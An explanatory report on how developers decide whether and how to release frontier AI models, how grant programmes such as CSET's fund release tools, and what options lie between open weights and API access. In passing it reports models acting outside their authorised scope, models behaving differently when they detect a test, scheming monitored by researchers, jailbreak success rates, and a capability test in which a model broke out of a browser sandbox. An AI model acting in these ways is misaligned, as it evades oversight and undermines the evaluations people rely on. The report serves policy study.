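# Tools for deciding whether and how to release frontier AI models, and the grants that fund them

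## What a release decision involves and why developers lack tools for it

A company that has finished training an AI model must decide whether to release it, to whom and in what form. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are general-purpose systems whose capabilities are at or near the most advanced available. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The company can publish the weights, known as an open-weight release, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Or it can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. There are many options between these two.

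Developers also build safeguards, meaning any measures that make harmful use or harmful behaviour less likely. Some sit outside the model, such as filters and account checks. Others come from training, as when a developer teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Businesses adapt models to their own work by fine-tuning them, which means briefly training them further on new examples. Fine-tuning can also remove trained safeguards, including these refusals.

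OpenAI had to decide twice in the autumn of 2026 whether to release a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in late September the company held back an update called GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, despite rating its cybersecurity capability "Critical", the upper of the two danger levels in the company's own scheme, according to the safety document quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

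### The questions inside the decision

Release decisions are "many and multidimensional", according to the *Call for Research Ideas* from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. When CSET offered grants in 2024 to researchers who would build better methods for making these decisions, it objected to the way public argument often reduces them to whether a model should be "open" or "closed". The decisions involve roughly six questions.

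- How large are the risks and the benefits, and how should the developer weigh them? Other industries use cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and robust decision making, a method from climate planning that tries each option against many possible futures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI largely untested. They think cost-benefit analysis in particular a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many of the harms have no obvious price.
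- Whom should the developer admit? It can open a model to everyone, to paying customers, or to a small group it has vetted.
- What may those people modify? Some get answers only, some get a fine-tuning service, and some get the weights. Each step gives outside researchers and businesses more to work with and leaves the developer less control.
- What should the developer disclose? *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies make public, found seven developers that disclose the stages of a model's release and seven that disclose the levels of risk they would treat as unacceptable. Companies shared little about how people use their models.
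- How will it monitor use? A developer cannot correct abuse that it never sees, yet many customers would rather it kept none of their data. Some developers are nearly blind here. IBM and Writer, which supply models to other businesses, told the Index that they lack information from those businesses about how much people use the models and for what.
- When should it withdraw the model or narrow access? Behind an API this takes a configuration change. Nobody can recall weights from the computers of strangers.

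The answers constrain one another. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone access, allows every modification and gives up the ability to withdraw the model. Monitoring does not divide as clearly between open and closed models. CSET doubted two common assumptions about it: that it is a solved problem for closed models and that it is hopeless for open ones.

The decision also starts before public release, because companies often use a new model inside the firm (internal deployment) well before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with controls for each. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. Withholding a model from the public leaves some of the risk in place, since the company may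 still use it internally. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

### Why generality makes the decision hard

A company that builds a system to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays can test it on X-rays with known diagnoses, compare its errors with a radiologist's, and decide whether it is good enough. The test can closely resemble the system's use because the system has only one. CSET drew this contrast between earlier AI systems and the new general ones, for which it is "far from straightforward to determine what they can and cannot do". A frontier model writes software, answers chemistry questions, drafts contracts and carries out long tasks on a user's computer. Nobody has a complete list of what else it can do, so developers can't test for everything.

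This breaks the first step of risk management under the established standards, in which an organisation states what a product is for, who will use it and where the product ends and its surroundings begin. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the existing AI versions of these standards mostly date from before frontier models and address narrow systems. A general model has too many intended uses to list, and its developer must also consider foreseeable misuse, which most organisations do not catalogue systematically. The product's boundary is also unclear, because one firm may train a model, a second fine-tune it and a third build it into a product for hospitals. No standard method exists for recording which firms depend on which others or what each is responsible for. CSET had a similar concern about assurance, the work of establishing that a system will behave as it should. On the page for its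 *Foundational Research Grants* programme, it judges that existing approaches do not appear well suited to large deep-learning systems.

Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) do not by themselves reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. The second International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in 2026, calls this the "evaluation gap", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. A striking success can mislead in the same way. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) describes a mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified the proof, but verifying a proof does not show how the model would behave in other work.

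Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026). This makes them harder to test than an X-ray classifier, which does not change its behaviour when it is being tested. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, records more signs of this awareness than in the previous model.

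In July 2026, OpenAI found that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed failures in a model trained to work for long stretches without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the failures, which appeared during limited use by staff. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole run of actions, and then restored limited access. This is a fair argument for widening access in small steps, but it also shows that OpenAI learned which tests it needed by using the model first.

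### The gap CSET described, and how much of it remains

In 2024, CSET complained that developers had few agreed practices for release decisions and that different parties held "extremely different estimations" of the risks and benefits. It also complained that much of the work on these problems happened in private at companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so policymakers and the public could not easily judge the outcome, and that smaller developers faced the same questions with fewer resources. CSET hoped that public tools would help outsiders hold the large companies to account and help smaller developers make better decisions.

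Some of this has since improved. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025. These policies are a developer's own rules for linking risk levels to safeguards and release decisions. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. Access for outside evaluators has also improved somewhat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four of them "deep access" to internal models and systems, partly to meet a commitment it made to the White House.

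Companies have been slower to agree on thresholds than to publish them. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply their published thresholds in different ways. Some do not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others add a prescribed set of protections and carry on. An outsider who reads that models from two companies have each crossed a "high" threshold still does not know whether the models are equally dangerous.

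OpenAI now makes the same complaint. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits and shared measures of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company cited its own pause in training that September as the kind of decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this, since the pause set it back against its rivals and common rules would bind them too. But METR and Ziosi's group, which have no such interest, reached similar conclusions.

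The second complaint, about differing estimates of risk, may be the hardest to resolve. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some insiders believed that researchers can work out how to control the newest models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. These anonymous sources are not a representative sample and may lean towards the worried. Still, many of them presumably drew opposite conclusions from much the same internal evidence. If so, more disclosure will not settle the disagreement without an accepted way to turn evidence into a decision.

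### Tools, commentary and law

In its call, CSET asked for three kinds of work. The first was methods for assessing risk and reaching a decision before release, including ways to handle uncertainty and unprecedented dangers. The second was options that capture some benefits of both open and closed release. The third was methods for monitoring a model after release and correcting problems. CSET said its aim was "not simply to produce commentary".

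A release tool is any method, framework, test or software that helps someone decide whether, how or to whom to release a model. An essay on the merits of openness can be right and still give a developer nothing to apply to its next model. The distinction is a little blurry, though. CSET welcomed position papers provided they connected to the practical realities of release decisions, so the criterion is whether a developer or an observer can use the work, whatever its form.

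*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) is a tool in this sense. It models release as a game between a defender and an adversary. Under a public release, both get the newest model. Under a "pre-release", the defender gets it alone for a time while the adversary stays one generation behind. The analysis covers the successive steps between five real models, from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and solves the game 150 times for each step with different draws of the uncertain quantities. Pre-release was the better choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. For the largest jump in offensive ability, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the figure was 95%, with a median head start of 12 rounds. Nearly everything in such a model is open to objection. The answer depends on estimates of what attackers and defenders can do with each system, somebody must still translate rounds into weeks, and the comparison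 covers only two of many release regimes. But a critic can change an estimate, run the game again and see whether the advice changes.

California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, legally requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Neither passage specifies where to set the thresholds or how to measure against them. Developers must work out the method themselves, which if anything increases the need for tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties and relies on the law's thresholds for computing power. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework,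 sets out OpenAI's own approach to severe risks, sometimes with different definitions of catastrophe.

### One result, three decisions

Even an excellent test doesn't settle whether or how to release a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which experts had GPT-6 Astra, the first of the Astra models, work on a hardened web browser. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a certain file, the attack broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

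One reader of that result could argue for keeping the model in. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. That is far better than the 59% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it means that about one request in twelve got past the refusals, and a patient attacker can keep trying. (OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the refusals, so this is not the rate at which attacks would succeed.)

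A second reader could want only defenders to have the model, and as soon as possible. Browser maintainers need to find the same flaws to fix them, and a head start is most valuable when the jump in ability is large. *The Oracle's Gambit* follows this reasoning.

OpenAI took a third course. It delayed parts of the development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and concluded that they were sufficient under its own framework. It planned a general release, with the advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a small group of testers and later made more widely available for defensive work.

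All three readers accept the test but disagree about how determined the attackers are, how well the safeguards will hold and how soon someone else will release something similar, none of which the browser experiment measured.

Companies' own rules leave room for judgment in release decisions. Meta's leadership team reads a review of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and may then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this rule, gives Meta 75% for its decision procedure and asks for more detail on who decides and when. Companies can also change their rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such documents, compares two versions of one developer's policy. Under the earlier version, the company would not externally release a model found to pose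 "high" risk. The later version allows the company to deploy such a model if its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" or lower.

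## How grant programmes commission release tools

Researchers outside the AI companies who want to build release tools need funding from outside those companies, or from a developer on terms that leave them some independence. The funder has to describe a tool that does not exist yet clearly enough that applicants it doesn't know can propose to build it and reviewers can choose between the proposals. CSET's 2024 call for proposals is a useful example because CSET published the full terms and focused them on the release decision.

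### Foundational Research Grants

CSET's own fellows and analysts do most of its research, but its Foundational Research Grants programme (FRG), which CSET still described as new in 2023, pays outside technical teams. They study technical questions that could matter for national security over the long term, and CSET wants the answers to inform strategy and policy. CSET lists four areas of interest: assurance for general-purpose systems, the risks and regulation of frontier AI, security measures that keep unauthorised people away from powerful models, and technical ways for outsiders to examine a company's private systems without compromising its privacy, security or intellectual property.

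Helen Toner directs the programme, with support from Andrea Guerrero. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives Toner's title as Director of Strategy and Foundational Research Grants.

Most of CSET's early money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation awarded $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch the centre, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. These sums come to $101.92 million, which agrees with CSET's statement that its "main funder" had raised total funding above $100 million. (An article on CSET's website puts what is apparently the last of these grants at $42 million. The foundation's own figure is the safer one.)

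This money probably also pays for FRG, though CSET's page for the programme doesn't list a funder. Open Philanthropy describes both 2021 grants as general support, which a recipient can spend largely as it sees fit. The dates also fit, since CSET expected the last grant to sustain it through 2025 and told applicants to the 2023 call to finish their projects by December 2025. But this evidence is circumstantial, and CSET may have used other donors' money as well.

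Open Philanthropy funded CSET to improve the advice policymakers receive about AI. Among other reservations, it worried that drawing attention to the subject could lead to premature regulation. It also disclosed that Toner had been a senior research analyst at the foundation before joining CSET's founding team.

### From a question to a tool

CSET's 2023 call for work on assurance kept close to the aim of advising policymakers. CSET wanted projects to answer whether governments should expect general-purpose systems to become safe enough for high-stakes use. A team could argue that existing techniques would be enough with small extensions, that assurance would remain a problem, or that it posed no special problem in the first place.

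For the 2024 call, CSET kept most of the terms but now asked grantees for methods that developers and outside observers could apply to the next model. It did not specify what form the methods should take. As a starting point, it suggested earlier work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and on remote audits, in which an outsider tests a model without receiving a copy of it. It also pointed to training methods that make a published model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes, and to "deployment corrections", the steps a company can take when it discovers a problem after release. CSET welcomed established methods from other fields as well.

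CSET said in a footnote that it wanted work to develop guidance on when publishing a model's weights is responsible. Responsible scaling policies, an early kind of frontier safety policy, gave no such guidance because the companies that had adopted them did not plan to publish their models' weights. CSET also asked how developers might measure the broader effects of releases on society, since most analyses look at only one model.

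Applicants could ask for up to $750,000, the same ceiling as in 2023, and CSET was also open to much smaller requests for simpler work such as position papers. Indirect costs, which are overheads such as buildings and administration, were capped at 10%. If that means 10% of the whole award, a team with the full sum had at least $675,000 for research. The principal investigator had to work at an institution of higher education or a nonprofit research organisation, so neither AI companies nor commercial testing firms could lead a project. Institutions outside the United States could apply, though CSET warned them of extra paperwork.

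CSET ran the selection in four stages.

1. Expression of interest, due 3 July 2024. Applicants emailed one or two pages with the people, the host institution, a rough cost and a duration. They had up to 200 words for the goals, 200 for the research approach and 300 for the work's relevance to the call.
2. Discussion, 3 to 26 July. FRG's leaders invited selected applicants to between one and three informal calls to develop the idea.
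3. Proposal, due 6 September. The applicants whom CSET invited to continue wrote four to six pages covering scope, milestones and budget.
4. Final selection, by 4 October. Reviewers chose projects for their feasibility and relevance.

This is a light process by academic standards. Applicants could find out whether CSET was interested before writing a full proposal, and the expression of interest did not commit them to final details. The process also gave FRG's staff a good deal of influence, since they could steer an idea towards what they wanted before the reviewers saw it. That is probably a sensible trade-off when the aim is a usable tool and many applicants have never had to make a release decision.

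The document's summary allows a duration of 3 to 24 months, but its detailed terms allow 6 to 24. Both passages give 6 to 24 in the 2023 call, so CSET may have lowered the minimum in the summary and overlooked the detailed terms.

The 24-month maximum matters more, because a team that won an award in October 2024 and used the full term would finish in October 2026, between OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and its release of GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, any tool that depended on the specific abilities of 2024's models would have needed rebuilding.

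CSET did not offer access to any company's models or require applicants to show that a developer had agreed to try the result. Applicants had to argue for the work's practical relevance in their 300 words.

### The grantees

FRG selected a new cohort of grantees at the end of 2024 to expand the toolkit for release decisions, according to the annual report from CSET, which does not name them in that passage. The programme's own page lists nine grantees but does not record which call each one answered or how much each received. Four of them work directly on release:

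- Peter Henderson at Princeton University studies the safety of different release strategies.
- Percy Liang and Daniel Ho at Stanford University study what type of access an auditor needs in order to examine a frontier model meaningfully.
- The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, is producing a framework for monitoring AI agents after deployment. Agents are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with limited supervision.
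- Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett at the University of California, Berkeley, work on defining thresholds for intolerable risk.

These subjects closely match the 2024 call, so some or all of the four probably belong to the cohort, though CSET does not say so in either place.

The rest of the list shows that a grant's subject is an unreliable guide to which call funded it. Tim Rudner at New York University works on quantifying uncertainty in large language models, which would suit the 2024 call, where uncertainty was a listed topic, but also the 2023 call on assurance almost as well. The Python Software Foundation received money to improve the reporting of security incidents at the Python Package Index, a public store where programmers download code. That fits neither call, so FRG seems to make some grants outside them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for examining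 private data and models, was already an FRG grantee when it helped Anthropic and the UK government with a joint test in 2024, so its award presumably came before the new cohort's.

### The call on internal deployment

FRG's latest call concerns the risks from frontier models that companies use internally. CSET marks it as "in progress", and the two earlier calls are closed. A listing of CSET's programme on Grantable, a commercial grants database, gives a ceiling of $1 million and a rolling deadline, but these terms are unconfirmed and Grantable last updated the listing in May 2025.

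If the date is right, CSET chose this subject more than a year before it drew wide attention. In July 2026, an AI-driven cyberattack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Toner then argued in *Fortune* that oversight must extend beyond tests before release to the advanced systems that companies use themselves, according to a summary on CSET's *AI Governance* page. Release tools are harder to apply to those systems, because staff may already be using them when the tests begin.

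### Other funders and their terms

FRG's rules prevent a developer from leading a project, but developers supply part of the AI Safety Fund's money. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 and has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from philanthropic partners (Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations). The four companies are also the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, the outside body that had administered it, announced that it was closing. This arrangement does not prove interference, but companies that make release decisions have obvious reasons to prefer research that will not embarrass them, and Meridian's closure removed one safeguard against that preference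 influencing the grants.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, names 11 recipients selected from over 100 proposals. They share more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. The fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Many of the funded projects test for dangerous capabilities. SecureBio, for example, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Apollo Research is building monitors to detect scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims. The recipients include commercial firms such as Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights, which could not have led an FRG project.

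Thinking Machines, an AI developer, runs a grant programme by itself. According to its *Safety Research Grants*, applicants send a one-page project summary with the investigators' CVs, and the company reviews proposals within a week of the 25 September deadline. It then works with the chosen teams for up to six months, providing access to models, support and scheduled check-ins.

Besides funding CSET, Coefficient Giving has commissioned work on capability evaluations directly, because it concluded that current tests are not mature enough for the decisions that depend on them. In a request for proposals that is now closed, it sought three kinds of project: harder tests of what AI agents can do, research into what test results mean, and better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, accepted applications from anyone, including for-profit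 companies. It suggested spending no more than an hour on the first form, expected a full proposal to take two to six hours, and aimed to answer each within about three weeks. A staff member would then investigate the promising projects and help applicants finalise their plans and budgets. Most applicants rejected at the first step would get no feedback.

Governments fund this work too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, has a Challenge Fund that drew over a hundred applications in its first three months. AISI had planned to pay grantees when they completed their projects, which small organisations could hardly afford. After hearing from applicants, it switched to paying monthly in arrears, so grantees still spend the money first but recover it within weeks. AISI also brought the fund's priority areas closer to its own research agenda,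 so it largely pays for research that its own teams want.

*AI Forge* describes a programme that DARPA, the US military research agency, runs with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. The programme is for university-led teams and covers 15 research challenges in interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control and resistance to attack. Griffin (2026), writing on the blog of a company that sells help with grant applications, expects awards of roughly $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. If so, the largest award would be four times FRG's 2024 ceiling.

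| Programme | Who pays | Who may apply | Work sought | What the grantee gets besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRG's 2024 call (CSET) | CSET, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder | Universities and nonprofit research organisations | Tools and frameworks for release decisions | Informal calls with FRG's leaders during selection |
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | Four developers and several philanthropies | Recipients include universities, nonprofits and companies | Safety research, especially tests of dangerous capability | No other support advertised |
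| Request on capability evaluations (Coefficient Giving) | A foundation | Anyone, including companies | Harder tests, a better science of testing, access for evaluators | Help from staff in finalising the plan and budget |
| Challenge Fund (AISI) | The UK government | Applicants in the UK and abroad | Research in AISI's priority areas | Webinars with AISI's research teams and guidance on costs for applicants |
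| Safety Research Grants (Thinking Machines) | One developer | Named investigators, apparently with or without an institution | Work on the safety of open-weight or closed models | Model access and support for up to six months |
| AI Forge (DARPA) | The US government | University-led teams | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack for national security | Access to frontier-scale computing and models |

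Grant programmes outnumber the independent funders behind them. The foundation that supplied most of CSET's early funding also commissioned capability evaluations under its own name. Schmidt Sciences contributes to the AI Safety Fund and is also a partner, with Google DeepMind and the British government research funder ARIA, in a $10 million funding call on the safety of interacting AI agents (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). A researcher whose project does not appeal to a handful of philanthropies, developers and government bodies may have few other places to seek funding.

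### How closely to specify the tool

Coefficient Giving gave applicants much more specific requirements than CSET did, at least for tests of AI agents. Each test had to measure an ability, such as offensive hacking or automated AI research, that matters in a plausible route to global catastrophe. It had to have "construct validity", meaning that scores should track real-world performance. The foundation also wanted tasks hard enough to stay useful as models improve, and thought this would probably require problems that take leading human experts days or longer. Builders had to document the test conditions and keep some representative questions private, because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

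The foundation also preferred tests that give partial credit, include human scores for comparison, and work with Inspect, a free testing framework from AISI. Tests that work with Inspect can run in software that evaluators already use.

A detailed specification lets reviewers compare proposals, but the funder has to know what it needs. A funder can realistically know this for capability tests, since researchers have built many of them and learned how they fail. A framework for intolerable risk, or a new form of release between published weights and an API, would have been much harder to specify. CSET's looser call left room for such work, but its reviewers might have to weigh software against a policy analysis, with little beyond relevance, feasibility and technical merit to guide them.

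Thinking Machines' criteria fall somewhere between the two. The company judges relevance and feasibility, as CSET did, and asks for construct validity in proposals on evaluation. It also considers how easily other people could implement the method, reproduce it and apply it in different settings. None of CSET's criteria comes as close to assessing whether anyone will use the result.

DARPA states its challenges as questions, and some of the answers could serve as release tools. One challenge is to build evaluations that predict how an AI agent will perform in operation. Another is to keep a verifiable record of a system's components, including what has changed since the previous version. But DARPA intends the evidence for officials who must decide whether a system is dependable enough for a military or intelligence mission. They are adopting the system for a known purpose, so they have less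 need than a developer to consider what millions of strangers might do with it.

### Access, time and a named user

Researchers need the developer's consent to study an unreleased model, whereas they can download an open-weight one. A grant from CSET did not provide that consent. Thinking Machines gives grantees access along with the grant. This is convenient for both sides, but the company chooses the projects, controls the models and hears about progress at the check-ins, so a grantee with unwelcome findings is in a weak position.

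DARPA involved the companies earlier, at a workshop in January 2026 where eight frontier AI companies, officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and others agreed on the research challenges. Companies that helped choose the questions are presumably more willing to open their models to the people answering them. But they gained a say in which weaknesses academics will study. DARPA reduces this problem somewhat by concentrating on research with no immediate commercial payoff, which the companies would be unlikely to fund on their own.

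Funders also differ in speed. CSET took about three months in 2024 from the deadline for expressions of interest to final selection, and over four months the year before. The AI Safety Fund issued its requests in late 2024 and the Forum announced the grantees in December 2025, although recipients may have heard and begun work well before then. Thinking Machines promises a review within a week. Shorter projects are more likely to finish while the models they examine are still in use, but six months is too short for some tools, such as monitoring frameworks, which need time in operation before anyone knows whether they catch problems.

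DARPA plans to update its list of challenges every six months while the programme runs. CSET's 2024 applicants worked from a single document, though they could set milestones and presumably renegotiate them.

Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, decided what to fund by first identifying who would need the tools and when. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge judged that the office lacked the means to test for the right risks. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports five grants worth just under $1.2 million in total. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to the research organisation FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month effort on the same subject. Both organisations were working for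 the AI Office. A further $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of evaluation results, built on a data format that, according to Founders Pledge, CAISI has already adopted.

Because a regulator was waiting for the work, these grantees had less need to persuade anyone that it was relevant, but also less freedom to decide that the regulator was asking the wrong question. Founders Pledge spent the remaining third of the money on the politics around such tools. Of this, $100,000 went to polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, and $301,600 went to helping about 130 organisations coordinate their responses to events such as major model releases.

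## Release options between published weights and no access

When CSET asked in 2024 for release options that combine some benefits of open and closed models, researchers already had terms for them. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that the debate over publishing AI research had focused on which information to share. But a model is also a tool, and people can use it without owning a copy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) then arranged the ways organisations had released generative models between 2018 and 2022 on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open.

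Structured access, as Shevlane uses the term, is controlled interaction between a user and a model that usually stays on the developer's machines. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes and how often. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model, for example by fine-tuning it to remove refusals, or by building a copy.

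Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same effect by publishing some parts of a system and holding back others. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could generate the offensive answers as well as the harmless ones, and everyone else could generate none.

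### Seven options

| Option | What users gain | What the developer can see and stop | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access: staff only | Nothing, apart from examples the developer chooses to show | All use, if it monitors its own staff | Yes, at any time |
| Named partners: organisations the developer picks | The model for agreed purposes, sometimes with fewer restrictions | All requests; it can cut off any partner | Yes, but partners keep what they have learned |
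| Vetted users: anyone may apply and must pass checks | The same, for people the developer had not thought of | All requests, plus each applicant's identity and stated purpose | Yes, account by account |
| Public API | Anyone can use the model and build products on it | Requests and answers, but much less about who sends them | Yes, though customers' products stop working |
| API with fine-tuning | Users can adapt the model to their own work | The training examples too; it can refuse a proposed change | Yes, since it also holds the adapted versions |
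| Downloadable weights | Users can run, study and alter the model privately | Almost nothing after the download | No |
| Weights with code and data | Users can also examine the training data and rebuild the model differently | Almost nothing | No |

Solaiman's list differs slightly from this one because she counts staged release as a separate level, although it is a way of moving between levels. She also treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as separate from the form of access. A developer can in principle gate a download too, which puts some obstacle in the way, but Solaiman considers this unreliable because researchers pass files to colleagues and the developer can't fully monitor them.

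The largest change comes between fine-tuning through an API and downloadable weights. Even a developer that keeps the weights private can't undo everything. A user who found a security flaw with the model's help still knows about it after losing access, and a competitor can collect the model's answers and train a new model on them, a practice called distillation. Outsiders have also learned facts that a developer withheld. According to Solaiman, they worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API, using a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective.

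Shevlane thought developers could make the hosted options much more useful to researchers. A researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings could send an analysis program to the developer, which would run it and return the results. This would recover some of the benefits of published weights, but somebody has to build and run the service, and many academic laboratories can't afford to do this for their own models. Shevlane therefore suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities.

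Companies now use the term "trusted access" for programmes that give vetted users capabilities blocked in the public version of a model. Trusted access is a form of structured access in which the controls depend on the user.

### The argument for staged release

Staged release means widening access in steps and reviewing the evidence between them. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes from the smallest to the largest over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. The argument for staging goes roughly like this:

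1. A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back.
2. Use by a small group reveals hazards that tests missed, early enough for the developer to act.
3. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.
4. So the developer should begin with a small group and publish the weights, if at all, only at the end.

Hardly anyone disputes that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and licences do little to change this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the developer could learn something during the delay that might change its decision. Otherwise, it would face the same decision later.

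In 2026, use by OpenAI's own staff exposed failures that the company's tests of a long-running model had missed. Early users are good at finding accidents and odd behaviour, but they are much less likely to show how a criminal would use the model, since the developer chose them partly to keep criminals out. A developer that vets users more strictly therefore learns less about deliberate misuse. Other harms take longer to appear than most companies will wait. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

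Another weakness of the GPT-2 release, Shevlane notes, is that the smaller versions were worse at almost everything, and people who use a weak model may never encounter the hazards of a strong one. He does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI could not control what people did with each version once it was out.

Staged release also requires the developer to keep the weights secure until it chooses to publish them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

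Delay disadvantages everyone outside the first group. Customers can usually tolerate waiting for a better product, but a hospital's security team may be worse off, because it has to defend old software without a tool that larger organisations already have.

### A worked example

Suppose immediate release is worth 100 units, and staged release is worth 90 because the benefits arrive later. With probability p, the model has a hazard that would cause 1,000 units of harm. If the hazard exists, staged release would reveal it 60% of the time, early enough to prevent all the harm.

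- Immediate release is worth 100 − 1,000p on average.
- Staged release is worth 90 − 400p, because 40% of hazards still get through.

Staging is better when 600p > 10, or when p exceeds about 1.7%. More generally, p has to exceed the loss from the delay divided by the harm that staging would prevent if the hazard were real. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Assumption | Staging wins when p exceeds |
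|---|---|
| The original example | 1.7% |
| A developer that catches the hazard withdraws the model and loses the whole 90 | 1.8% |
| Early users reveal little, so staging catches the hazard 5% of the time | 20% |
| The model is behind an API, and withdrawal after an immediate launch would prevent 40% of the harm anyway | 5% |
| A rival publishes a similar model first, so 80% of the harm happens whatever the developer does | 8.3% |
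| The same rival also takes customers, so the delay costs 20 instead of 10 | 16.7% |

The benefits lost when a model is withdrawn, which the original example ignores, matter very little. The developer's ability to learn from early users matters far more, but companies seldom publish estimates of it. Staging is most valuable before a release of weights, because a developer that offers a model through an API can still withdraw it after launch and so gains less from waiting. Waiting still helps in that case, because much of the damage may come in the first days.

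Rivals can make staged release less effective. Özcan and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in the hands of someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, so the two models may not have been equally risky. If they were, Anthropic's caution would have protected people from only one of them.

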